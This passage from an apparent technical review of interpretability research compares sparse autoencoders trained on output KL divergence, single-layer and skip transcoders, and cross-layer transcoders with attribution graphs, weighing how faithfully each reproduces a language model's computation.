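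The local SAE's latents also pointed in more similar directions than those of the other two SAEs. Braun and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each latent's direction and its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary, where 1 means identical directions. The average was 0.166 higher for the local SAE than for the end-to-end SAE and 0.04 higher than for the downstream SAE. They take tight clusters as a sign of feature splitting, and some examples are consistent with that. The local SAE had separate latents for "led by", "stop by", "posted by" and "killed by", while the downstream SAE's latents responded to "by" or "from" across many contexts. In one region of a map of the layer 6 latents, 67 local latents and only 3 downstream ones promoted words that open a new thought, such as "Moreover".

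At layer 10, one region had 593 latents from the local SAE and only 2 from the downstream SAE. It contained directions pointing away from the high-variance direction that hardly affects the output. A dictionary trained on the output apparently does not have to track that high-variance direction. But training on the output did not reduce splitting everywhere. At layer 6, the downstream SAE had 48 latents in a region devoted mostly to the marker between documents, where the local SAE had 2.

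### Right output, different route

The main objection to end-to-end training is that the later layers may reach the right prediction by a different route than in the original model. Braun and colleagues raise this problem of mechanistic faithfulness themselves. Suppose a model normally uses a particular attention step to predict "are" after a plural subject, and some MLP neuron, normally active only in lists, also makes "are" more likely. An SAE could learn a latent that activates the neuron instead. The KL divergence would be low, but a researcher who studied the latent would learn something false about how the model handles plurals. Freezing the model's weights does not prevent this, because the neuron was already in the model.

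Plain end-to-end SAEs do seem to reach the model's output through different intermediate computations. With an end-to-end SAE, the activations at every later layer were much further from the original than with a local SAE, even though the two SAEs increased the loss by nearly the same amount. Many different dictionaries can evidently produce the same output, since two end-to-end SAEs trained from different random starting points learned quite different directions, whereas two local SAEs learned similar ones.

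End-to-end reconstructions change the model's later computation partly because they are much shorter vectors than the originals. At layer 10, excluding the first position, they averaged only 15% of the original activation's length, compared with 91% for the local SAE. The model can partly compensate, because each later layer rescales the residual stream before using it. But the outputs of those layers keep roughly their usual size, so they make up a much larger share of the residual stream than normal.

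Downstream reconstruction is meant to keep the model's computation close to the original. The rationale is sound because the later layers are fixed, so if the activations at one layer matched the originals exactly for every token, everything after that layer would match too. In practice the match is approximate. In the later layers, the downstream SAE's error was nearly the same as the local SAE's, and it needed about half as many active latents as the local SAE for a similar increase in loss. Its directions were also stable across random initializations.

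At layer 6, the downstream SAE needed about nine more active latents per token than the plain end-to-end SAE, although its loss increase was slightly lower. Braun and colleagues concede that the added loss terms may bring back some features with little functional importance, since the terms still penalize squared error, but in later layers. For the same reason, squared error in later layers is an imperfect test of whether the route has changed. It can be large because of directions that do not affect the model's output, and small even when an important direction is wrong. An error as small as the local SAE's does not imply a faithful route either, because local SAEs also disturb the later layers. Most of the downstream SAE's directions had close counterparts in the local SAE, but a distinct group did not.

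Training directly on a measure of success also risks Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Braun and colleagues answer that interpretability should prefer explanations that account for more of the model's performance, so optimising for that makes sense. This is a good reason to include KL divergence in the objective, but the plural example would still pass any test based only on the output. Bushnaq and colleagues later looked for the problem in transcoders trained end to end by testing them under conditions not used in training, since a faithful substitute should do about equally well in all conditions.

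### A short fine-tune at the end

End-to-end training requires extra compute beyond the second run of the model. Ordinarily, researchers can compute activations once, shuffle them, train many SAEs on them and skip the layers above the one they are studying. Training on the output rules out all of these savings. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) estimates that, for six SAEs at a middle layer, losing them could increase the compute needed to collect activations 48-fold.

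His alternative is to train on squared error as usual and add KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens, which is between 0.5 and 10% of a typical training run. The loss for this stage is

½(‖x − x̂‖² + α · KL), with α = ‖x − x̂‖²/KL

The weight α is recalculated for every batch and treated as a constant, so both terms contribute equally and the total stays on the same scale as before. This lets the researcher keep the earlier sparsity settings. With KL divergence alone, the validation loss was almost the same but the squared error was much worse.

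The fine-tune reduced the loss increase by 20 to 50%. On the invented training curve used earlier, where a loss increase of 0.20 corresponded to 16% of pretraining compute recovered, that reduction would raise the share to between 23 and 39%. Karvonen compared the method with training on both terms throughout, using SAEs with 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B and 500 million tokens in total. The fine-tune did as well or better with 40, 80 or 160 active latents and took about half the time. With 20, it did worse and had not finished converging. With 160, squared error alone was about as good as training on both terms throughout, so the objective seems to matter most when few latents are active per token.

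The simplicity of the correction is the most informative result about the nature of the residue. Karvonen left the SAE unchanged and passed its output through a small added network, either a low-rank linear map or a tiny MLP. Each gave roughly 60% of the fine-tune's benefit, but adding one after the fine-tune gave almost no further improvement. Updating the SAE's own weights with rank-2 matrices, close to the lowest rank possible, gave over half of the benefit. Karvonen concludes that SAEs trained on squared error share an easily corrected source of error. That error clearly comes from poor fit. The 50 to 80% of the loss increase that remained after the fine-tune is still unexplained.

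Lower loss did not reliably produce better latents. Karvonen used SAEBench, a set of tests that measure how well latents match known concepts. One test, RAVEL, checks whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as a city's country, without affecting others, such as the language spoken there. Fine-tuned ReLU SAEs improved on RAVEL but got worse at removing a spurious association from a classifier. Fine-tuned TopK SAEs got worse on RAVEL and better at removing the association, though both changes were smaller.

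SAEs trained on both terms from the start scored notably lower on several tests, including RAVEL and one for feature absorption, despite a similar loss. This is in tension with Braun and colleagues' finding that end-to-end training did not reduce interpretability. However, the two studies used different tests, and Karvonen's combined loss penalises error at the SAE's own layer, which neither of the original end-to-end losses does. He suggests that correlations between neighbouring tokens may have harmed training, though a larger batch made little difference when he tried it for the fine-tune. He also says the low-scoring latents could be closer to what the model uses, if the model's own representations are messier than those that score well on the tests.

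### Adapting the model to the dictionary

The loss increase measures a mismatch between the reconstruction and the layers that receive it, so it can also be reduced by changing those layers. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the SAE fixed and fine-tuned the language model around it. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix:

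W₀x becomes W₀x + ABx

Training updated only A and B, to minimise the KL divergence between the adapted model with the SAE spliced in and the original model without it. On the Gemma Scope SAEs, training on 15 million tokens closed 30 to 55% of the loss gap. In these tests, Chen and colleagues adapted only the layers after the SAE, because changing earlier layers could have altered how many latents were active.

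The method also reached given loss levels faster than end-to-end SAEs did, by 3 to 20 times on Gemma 2 2B and 2 to 10 times on Llama 3.2 1B. On Llama, however, the end-to-end SAE eventually reached a lower loss. Chen and colleagues caution that their end-to-end SAEs may not have fully converged, even after more than a week of training.

Adaptation made the largest difference when several SAEs were used at once, because each SAE then receives the errors of those before it. In Llama 3.1 8B, adaptation lowered the model's loss from 3.55 to 2.45 with three SAEs and from 7.83 to 2.78 with seven. Researchers who trace a computation across layers usually add the SAEs' errors back to keep them from compounding, which leaves part of the computation uninterpreted.

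Whether closing the gap this way helps explain the original model depends on what the adapter does. It may correct a consistent error in the SAE's reconstruction, such as a component that is always too small. A researcher could then build the correction into the SAE and leave the model unchanged, which would explain the original model better. Alternatively, the adapted layers may compute the missing information from what the SAE has kept. The predictions would then improve through a computation that the original model never performed.

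Most of the evidence favours a simple correction over a new computational route. Adapting only the first layer after the SAE gave 88% of the reduction from adapting all the later layers. Adaptation also brought the later activations slightly closer to the original ones, whereas a new route would probably have moved them away. Karvonen found that adapting the model and fine-tuning the SAE gave overlapping benefits, as they would if both fixed the same fault.

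Although the average loss improved, it got worse on 37% of tokens, so the adapters also introduced a good deal of new error. Chen and colleagues did not test whether adapted models yield more faithful accounts of particular behaviours. An adapter also makes the explanation longer. It can have up to 3% as many parameters as the model, or about 60 million weights for a model of two billion, and nobody has interpreted them.

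They acknowledge that changing the model may be unacceptable for some purposes, but argue that anyone who already uses an SAE gets a more faithful combination of model and SAE. The combination's output is more faithful, but its value as an explanation of the original model is weakest when the adapters also change the layers before the SAE, because the SAE then decomposes activations that the original model never produced. In Karvonen's comparison, fine-tuning the SAE slightly outperformed even adapters on every layer and clearly outperformed adapters placed only after the SAE, so there is little reason to adapt the model for a single SAE. He did not run the comparison for many SAEs at once, where adaptation helped most.

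### Later objectives

By the end of 2025, SAEs trained on KL divergence were common enough to serve as a baseline for other methods. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) used two versions, one trained to preserve predictions on the passage containing the splice and the other to preserve predictions on the text that followed.

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* uses an objective between reconstructing activations and matching the model's final output, training SAEs to preserve what simple readouts can recover from the activations. At layer 8 of GPT-2, three such SAEs had an output KL divergence 1 to 2.6% lower than matching SAEs trained on squared error. Yet all three were worse at preserving the model's preference for the correct name over an incorrect one in a name-prediction task. An average over ordinary text can improve while a specific ability gets worse. End-to-end training has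 the same weakness because it also minimises an average.

Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, report a loss *below* the original model's. Their method picks a different layer for each token and trains one SAE on the chosen activations. To choose, it scores each layer by

sₗ = ⟨∇ log p(next token), hₗ⟩

where hₗ is the activation at layer l and the gradient shows how changing it would affect the log-probability of the token that actually comes next. A high score means that the layer's activation strongly supports the correct answer. In Llama 3.2 1B, with 64 active latents, splicing in the reconstructions lowered the loss by 0.20, while a standard TopK SAE raised it by 0.10. Zeng and colleagues attribute the improvement to the SAE's removal of components that do not contribute to the prediction.

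However, the choice of layer depends on the correct next token even during testing. Zeng and colleagues point out that the activation comes from an ordinary run of the model and contains no information about that token. But the choice among nine layers can still convey up to ln 9, or about 2.2 in the units of the loss, which is far more than the 0.20 improvement. Even if the choice conveyed nothing, a lower loss would not mean a smaller residue, because a spliced model that predicts better than the original does not reproduce the original's predictions.

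## Transcoders that imitate a single layer

A transcoder is a sparse network that imitates one step of the model's computation, usually an MLP. It predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input and replaces the MLP when spliced in. An SAE reconstructs the model's state at one point, and splicing in its output leaves every layer in place, so a good score does not explain how any layer works. For the same loss increase, a transcoder explains more than an SAE on the MLP's output because it accounts for the computation as well as the result.

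Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define a transcoder as

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

and train it to minimise

Loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

Here x is the vector entering the MLP. Apart from the target, the setup is almost the same as a standard SAE's. A transcoder is trained to predict the MLP's output from x, whereas an SAE trained on that output reconstructs its own input. Each latent i reads along the direction eᵢ (row i of W_enc) and writes along the direction dᵢ (column i of W_dec).

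### Reading connections from the weights

When an SAE latent before an MLP affects one after it, the effect passes through the MLP's neurons. An SAE latent typically combines a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the strength of the connection changes from text to text. An experiment on one prompt might show that a latent for Polish surnames activates a later latent, but not whether it would do so on other prompts, or whether English surnames would have the same effect. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), which proposed transcoders at around the same time, gives the same reason for avoiding the MLP's nonlinearity.

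With transcoders in place of the MLPs, latent i in one layer contributes

zᵢ(x) · (dᵢ · eⱼ)

to the input of latent j in a later layer at the same token. The first factor depends on the text. The second is a dot product of two fixed vectors, so a researcher can calculate it without running the model. If dᵢ · eⱼ is 0.5, latent i adds 2 to the input of latent j whenever its own activation is 4. A similar formula covers contributions that attention carries from earlier tokens, with the attention score as an extra factor. Dunefsky and colleagues take those scores as given, so their method does not explain why the model attends to one token over another.

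Multiplying eᵢ by the vector for each token in the vocabulary similarly shows which tokens would activate a latent directly. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top tokens included "kowski", "chenko" and "owsky", which are endings of Eastern European surnames.

To test how much such information reveals, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to work out what individual latents respond to without seeing any of the text that activated them. In one case they traced a latent's inputs back to semicolons, years, surnames and an opening bracket, and guessed that it responded to semicolons in citations. The text that activated it most strongly included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

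Weights alone can mislead, however, because superposition makes the directions of unrelated features overlap. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues say in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* that this interference makes the raw connection strengths between transcoder latents hard to interpret. Two latents may have a large dot product even if they never activate on the same text.

### How transcoders compare with SAEs

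Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders and SAEs on GPT-2 small and on two models from the Pythia family, with 410 million and 1.4 billion weights. The SAEs reconstructed the MLP's output. At the same L0, the transcoders increased the loss by the same amount as the SAEs or less, and the gap appeared to widen in the larger models. But the researchers had tuned the learning rate for transcoders only, so better-tuned SAEs might have caught up. They conclude that transcoders are about as unfaithful to the model as SAEs, judged by loss. (These increases are not comparable with those for SAEs on the residual stream, which carries more than one MLP's output.)

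To compare interpretability, the researchers examined 50 random latents from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE on the MLP's input, without knowing which was which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's latents and 38 of the SAE's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of those, 6 of the transcoder's latents and 16 of the SAE's seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context.

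Dunefsky and colleagues also tested how GPT-2 small completes dates. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", the model tends to continue with a year later than 1737, and earlier research had traced much of this ability to one MLP. They ranked that MLP's neurons, and the latents of its transcoder, by how much their activations varied across 100 such prompts, then deleted all but the top few. With fewer than 24 units, the latents preserved the behaviour better than the neurons did. Performance dropped sharply when they added the 24th latent, which raised the probability of all years about equally. Even without that latent, the transcoder never matched the original model. A few latents captured most of the behaviour, but the whole dictionary still left part of it unexplained.

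### Skip transcoders

*Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2025) points out that the output of a transcoder with k active latents has to lie in the k-dimensional space spanned by those latents' write directions. Suppose an MLP's output is 0.3x plus a few sparse terms, where x is its input, a vector of 768 numbers. The 0.3x part is simple, but 32 active latents cannot reproduce it for arbitrary x.

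Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a term that can:

f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

The matrix W_skip connects the input directly to the output, and training adjusts it together with the latents. In the example, it could supply 0.3x, and the latents would supply the rest. Paulo and colleagues trained SAEs, plain transcoders and skip transcoders on Pythia 160M, with 32, 64 or 128 active latents. They also trained SAEs and skip transcoders on Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B.

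Paulo and colleagues found transcoder latents more interpretable than SAE latents on automated tests. Adding a skip connection made the transcoder approximate the MLP better without lowering its interpretability scores. But those scores cover only the latents, and a researcher still has to interpret the skip connection's matrix, W_skip. They left this for future work and suggested that a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into rank-one pieces ordered by size, might help.

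Whether the skip connection reduces the residue or hides some of it depends on how one counts complexity. It adds nothing to L0 and few weights. In Oldfield and colleagues' comparison, it increased a GPT-2 small transcoder from 37.7 to 38.4 million weights. It also preserves the main advantage of transcoders, because an earlier latent's effect through the skip connection is zᵢ · (eⱼ · W_skip dᵢ), where only zᵢ depends on the text. But if each rank-one piece of W_skip counted as a part, a GPT-2 small transcoder with 32 active latents could have up to 800 active parts on every token. The gain is a simplification only if W_skip turns out to have a few dominant pieces or some other readable structure.

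One way to find out how much of an MLP is linear is to replace it with a linear map and no latents. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) describes a test that fits such a map to 10,000 tokens by least squares, then measures the model's predictions with the map in place of the MLP. *Jump to Conclusions* (2023) found that linear maps could approximate MLPs to some extent, but that replacing MLPs with them did more damage than replacing attention. An MLP therefore has a linear part for the skip connection to capture, though even a large linear part may not matter much for the predictions. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), Shabalin and Piotrowski added a skip connection to a different sparse replacement for an MLP, which reduced the unexplained variance but not the KL divergence.

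Other researchers have replaced the latents with linear maps. Oldfield and colleagues' "mixture of decoders" activates a few maps per token, each transforming all the hidden units of a dense layer. In four models of up to 3 billion weights, it preserved the loss better than plain or skip transcoders at every sparsity level, with no more weights than the plain ones. Lindsey and colleagues use maps of rank 32 to 512. On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, their smallest version had lower error at a given L0 than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. The transcoders' error seemed to be levelling off, although the researchers say poor tuning may be why.

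These results support the view that some of the residue comes from using the wrong kind of part. In an example from Lindsey and colleagues, transcoders had separate latents for individual sums, such as 6 + 9 ending in 5, although the model probably adds with a more general geometric method. But comparing methods by L0 favors the alternatives, because L0 counts a map of rank 512 as one active part even though it can replace 512 latents that always activate together. Lindsey and colleagues also found it harder to interpret what their maps do than when they activate.

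### How a transcoder can memorise its training data

Mechanistic faithfulness matters more for transcoders than for SAEs. Olah argues that an SAE's latents only describe what the activations contain, so almost any understandable set is acceptable, whereas a transcoder's latents are supposed to show how the model gets from input to output.

His toy example is a layer that returns the absolute value of each entry in a list of numbers. It needs two ReLU units per entry:

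|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Most entries in the training data are zero, and the others are random numbers between −1 and 1. Transcoders trained on this layer recover the two units for each entry almost exactly. Olah then made 5% of the training examples identical copies of one list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder developed an additional latent, which contributes

p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

to the output. It activates on p and writes p. The original layer treats p like any other list, so the transcoder has memorised something that the layer has not.

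Training favours this latent because it is sparser. The faithful solution needs three active latents to reproduce p, one for each nonzero entry, while the memorising solution needs one. If λ = 1 and b = 2, the input p gives ReLU(3 − 2) = 1, so the memorising latent's output is exactly right. The transcoder can therefore lower its total loss under a sparsity penalty without increasing its error. If training strictly limits the number of active latents instead, the error also falls. With a limit of one, the best ordinary latent reproduces only one entry of p, so switching to the memorising latent reduces the squared error from 2 to 0.

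The difference appears when the input changes slightly. If the first entry of p drops from 1 to 0.9, the layer's first three outputs become (0.9, 1, 1). The memorising latent gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), because it treats the three entries as a unit. A test on the training distribution would rarely include such an input.

In Olah's experiments, memorisation depended on the product of the amount of repetition and the strength of the pressure towards sparsity. Training transcoders on real text involves both. But language models also memorise text that recurs often, and a latent that copies such a memory would be faithful to the model. The latent alone does not show whether the model or the transcoder memorised the text.

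Olah's proposed remedy is to compare Jacobians. A layer's Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the first three entries at p, the true Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the memorising latent's has ones everywhere. Olah adds a penalty for the difference:

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the MLP's Jacobian and the transcoder's, which is 6 in the example. Calculating whole Jacobians for a language model would take an enormous amount of compute, but the average of ‖J_MLP v − J_TC v‖² over random vectors v is proportional to this sum and takes much less compute to estimate. In the toy example, the penalty eliminated the memorising latent, although the latents for the three affected entries still pointed in slightly wrong directions.

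The remedy has a loophole. A transcoder could match the Jacobian using latents with large weights that are barely active, so they add little to the sparsity penalty. A perfect match may not even be desirable. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, its Jacobian includes small effects of those other features, and a good explanation should leave them out. Olah presents all of this as very preliminary. He also notes that a transcoder for a single layer can diverge only so far, because it has to match the model's own activations after just one nonlinear step. (Cross-layer transcoders, which write to several layers, are less constrained.)

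### Tests in language models

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a language model whose correct decomposition is known. They trained it on simple children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to activate per token, which made the neurons far easier to interpret than ordinary ones. They then trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer, each with 8,192 latents and 8 active at a time, so either could in principle recover the neurons' write directions exactly.

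The transcoder's reconstruction error was 0.01, compared with 0.038 for the SAE. Its write directions were closer to the true ones, with an average cosine similarity of 0.709 compared with 0.465. The transcoder still did better when the researchers changed the number of active latents or the sparsity rule. But a cosine similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so even in a layer with an exact sparse description, a transcoder can leave only 1% of the output unexplained and still recover many of the true parts poorly.

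Ordinary language models have no such answer key, but their neurons can serve as a reference. Shabalin, who co-wrote the skip transcoder paper, and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion weights. Many latents were near copies of single neurons, reading and writing in almost the same directions. These "neuron features" accounted for 58 to 83% of latent activations in the late layers of Gemma 3 models, but 13 to 25% in some transcoders the researchers trained themselves.

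The transcoder's faithfulness to the MLP seems to come mostly from its neuron features. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. It was also about 0.3 with the neuron features alone, but only about 0.05 with all the other latents together.

The score of 0.3 is less bad than it looks, because a transcoder with k active latents has a Jacobian of rank at most k. If the MLP's Jacobian were equally strong in all 2,560 dimensions, the best possible score with 50 latents would be √(50/2,560), or 0.14. Real Jacobians are uneven, so the best possible score is higher, but still unlikely to be near 1. Comparing the two groups of latents is more informative, although the comparison favours neuron features because the MLP's Jacobian is itself a sum with one term per neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski reply that a latent representing any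 real structure in the MLP should still improve the match. They did not test whether the latents respond correctly to larger changes in the input.

Retraining gave similar results. In pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting point, most of the latents that appeared in both were neuron features at nearly every size. Going from 32,000 latents to a million increased the number of shared latents only from 9,800 to 22,000. The layer has 20,480 neurons, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Larger transcoders therefore seem to add mostly latents that depend on the random start, which is some evidence against the idea that scale alone will uncover the model's true parts.

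Shabalin and Piotrowski also used the neurons directly, keeping only the most active ones on each token. This worked badly until they trained a linear map to correct the output. The KL divergence then fell below that of the transcoders, though the unexplained variance remained much higher. The map amounts to adjusting the direction in which each neuron writes, so unlike a skip connection, it adds no dense bypass. They trained it partly on KL divergence, whereas the transcoders were trained only to reconstruct the MLP's output, so some of its advantage could come from the training objective.

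Transcoder latents isolated narrow concepts better than neurons did. For each of 1,500 common two-word phrases, the researchers picked the latent and the neuron that best detected it, then checked whether the phrase appeared in the text that most strongly activated each one. It did for 75.6% of the latents and almost none of the neurons. But frequent phrases are the kind of repeated data that Olah's toy transcoder memorised, and Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model itself represents these phrases as separate features.

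## Cross-layer transcoders and whole-model replacement

A transcoder for one MLP explains one step of a language model's computation. To follow a prediction from the prompt to the next token, researchers have to replace every MLP. They can train a separate transcoder for each layer, but near-identical latents then appear in layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a set of per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. The repetition comes partly from the model itself, because in many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, and new additions outweigh older information unless later layers write it again.

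*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) to collapse such chains. Each latent in a CLT reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one, so a single latent can replace a whole chain. On the Copenhagen prompt, the chain shrank to latents in layer 1.

### Building and training a CLT

Let xₗ be the residual stream at layer l and yₗ the output of the original model's MLP there. The CLT computes

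zₗ = JumpReLU(W_enc(l) xₗ)

ŷₗ = Σₖ W_dec(k→l) zₖ, summed over every layer k up to and including l

The first equation is an ordinary transcoder encoder. The second adds up what all the latents at layer l and earlier write to layer l. A latent that reads at layer 3 of a 17-layer CLT therefore has 15 write directions, one for each layer from 3 to 17. Such a CLT has 153 decoder matrices, nine times as many as the 17 in a set of per-layer transcoders.

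Training minimises

Loss = Σₗ ‖yₗ − ŷₗ‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(c ‖dᵢ‖ zᵢ)

where dᵢ is all of latent i's write directions joined into one long vector, and λ and c are constants that the researchers choose. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1. Once a latent is clearly active, making it more active costs almost nothing extra, so the penalty roughly counts active latents and causes little of the shrinkage that an L1 penalty does. Multiplying by ‖dᵢ‖ closes a loophole, because otherwise a latent could escape the penalty by having tiny activations and huge write directions.

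Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trained CLTs on two of the company's models. For an 18-layer research model, the CLTs had between 300,000 and 10 million latents in total. (The model has no MLP in its first layer, so its CLTs have 17 layers.) For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, they had between 300,000 and 30 million. Reconstruction error was measured as a share of the size of the MLP outputs and averaged over layers. The largest CLT on the 18-layer model had an error of about 11.5%, with an average of 88 latents active per token. The largest one on Haiku had an error of 21.7%, with 235 active. The error was thus nearly twice as high on Haiku, the more capable model, even though its CLT had three times as many latents and more than twice as many active per token.

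Training a CLT takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on an H100 GPU. They found that CLTs still did at least as well as per-layer transcoders given the same training compute, because CLTs needed far fewer latents to reach a given level of performance.

### Running the replacement on its own

The most direct test of a CLT is to replace all the MLPs with it and run the resulting model. In this global replacement model, attention works as usual and the CLT's estimate ŷₗ replaces each MLP's output. The test is harsh because errors compound. The CLT was trained only on activations from the original model, but here its errors at layer 1 change its input at layer 2, and so on through the network.

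The largest CLT for the 18-layer model matched the original model's top next token on 50% of test prompts. Per-layer transcoders matched it less often, and agreement rose with the number of latents. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts where the original model's top prediction was correct and its confidence was below 80%, to exclude tokens that are too easy to be interesting. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens. The 50% figure also can't be converted into a loss increase or a share of pretraining compute, because two models can have the same top token but assign very different probabilities to the other tokens.

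Even with that allowance, the gap is large. The CLT reproduced nearly 90% of the MLP outputs when given the correct inputs, but the full replacement model failed on half of these prompts.

### Matching the model on one prompt

A replacement that often predicts a different token is a poor basis for explaining why the original predicted what it did. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a second version, the local replacement model, separately for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record three things: the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one), the factors by which each layer rescales the residual stream before reading it, and the CLT's error at every layer and token,

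eₗ = yₗ − ŷₗ

The local model keeps the attention patterns and scaling factors fixed at their recorded values and adds eₗ, called an error node, to the CLT's output at each layer. The output at every layer is then ŷₗ + eₗ, which equals yₗ, so all the activations and the final prediction match the original model's exactly.

This agreement follows from how the errors are defined, since ŷₗ + eₗ = yₗ holds whatever ŷₗ is. A CLT whose latents never activated would match just as well, because the error nodes would supply the entire output. The errors also come from running the original model on the same prompt, so the local model cannot predict anything that the original has not already computed. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

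Error nodes are still useful, because they stop mistakes from compounding and show where in the computation the CLT falls short. The local model also has a simple structure. With attention and scaling fixed, the only nonlinearities left are in the latents themselves, and the input to each latent is a plain sum of contributions from earlier ones. Latent s contributes

A(s→t) = zₛ Σₗ dₛ(l) · Jₗ eₜ

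to the input of latent t. Here dₛ(l) is what latent s writes at layer l, eₜ is the direction that latent t reads, and Jₗ is a fixed matrix describing how the residual stream and the recorded attention carry information from one to the other. The sum covers the layers from where s reads up to the one before t.

In an attribution graph, every latent is a node and every contribution is an arrow, and the graph runs from the tokens of the prompt to the predicted token. Error nodes have no incoming arrows, so the graph shows what they affect but not what produced them.

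### Replacement and completeness scores

Since the output always matches, the share of the graph that depends on error nodes has to serve as the measure of the residue. Ameisen and colleagues first take the absolute value of every arrow and scale the arrows into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on every other along all possible paths is

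B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts from the prompt's tokens rather than from error nodes. The completeness score is more lenient. It is the average share of each node's direct inputs that does not come from error nodes, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more.

Suppose a token activates latent a, a activates latent b, and b promotes the output, with 20% of the input at each of the three steps coming from an error node. Completeness is 0.8, because every node receives 80% of its input from known sources. The replacement score is only 0.8³, or about 0.51, because the token's influence shrinks by 20% at each step.

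For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the CLT graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The per-layer transcoders' graph scored 0.78 and 0.37. The two methods therefore left about the same share of each step unexplained. On a different prompt, the average path was 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Raising each completeness score to the power of the corresponding path length gives 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40, close to the actual replacement scores. This rough calculation suggests that CLTs improve the replacement score mostly by shortening the paths, and only slightly by making each step more accurate.

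Even for a short prompt, a full graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers prune it and count what they remove as error. The trade-off for a prompt that the model completes with an acronym was as follows.

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 236 | 0.87 |

Raising completeness from 0.70 to 0.87 took more than four times as many nodes. Completeness also doesn't measure understanding, because a latent counts as explained even if no one can say what it responds to.

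Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They developed the method themselves, and they informally estimate that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that their published examples are the successes, and that even those capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

In one of the successes, Haiku completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contained Dallas latents that activated Texas latents, which combined with latents for capitals to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas latents in Haiku itself and activated California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

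The other extreme was a request for malware, written in scrambled spelling and random capitals, which the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had led to the refusal. Ameisen and colleagues find this unsurprising because the text was so unlike the CLT's training data. But it is an example of Hendrycks and Hiscott's worry that the unexplained part is largest in the unusual cases where safety matters most.

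### Whether the original model takes the same steps

Shorter paths improve an explanation only if the model's own computation is that short. Ameisen and colleagues point out that it may not be in the Copenhagen example. There, the per-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen latents activating a Denmark latent, after which the two groups reinforced each other over several layers. The CLT graph showed none of this interaction. If this interaction occurs in the model, the CLT has left out real steps, as in the toy logical network described earlier.

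To check the graphs, the researchers deleted latents one at a time in 20 prompts and recorded how downstream latents responded. The rank correlation between the influence predicted by the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. Part of this agreement comes from the method itself. When the researchers intervene on a latent, they hold the MLP outputs over a range of layers at chosen values, which almost guarantees that its direct effects will match the graph. The indirect effects are therefore the real test of the graph. In many experiments, the researchers also had to push a latent to a negative multiple of its original activation, not just to zero, before the model's prediction changed much. They suspect that the latents captured only part of the mechanism.

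A stricter test is to make the same small change in the local replacement model and in the original, then compare the effects on later layers. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the squared difference between them was about 40% of the size of the effect. The discrepancy grew considerably over further layers. The largest dictionaries, which had the lowest reconstruction error, were slightly less faithful than smaller ones. CLTs did not clearly beat per-layer transcoders. Their cosine similarities were about the same, and the per-layer version had a smaller error one layer after the change, though its errors then built up somewhat faster. A large gain in the replacement score therefore did not bring a comparable gain in mechanistic faithfulness.

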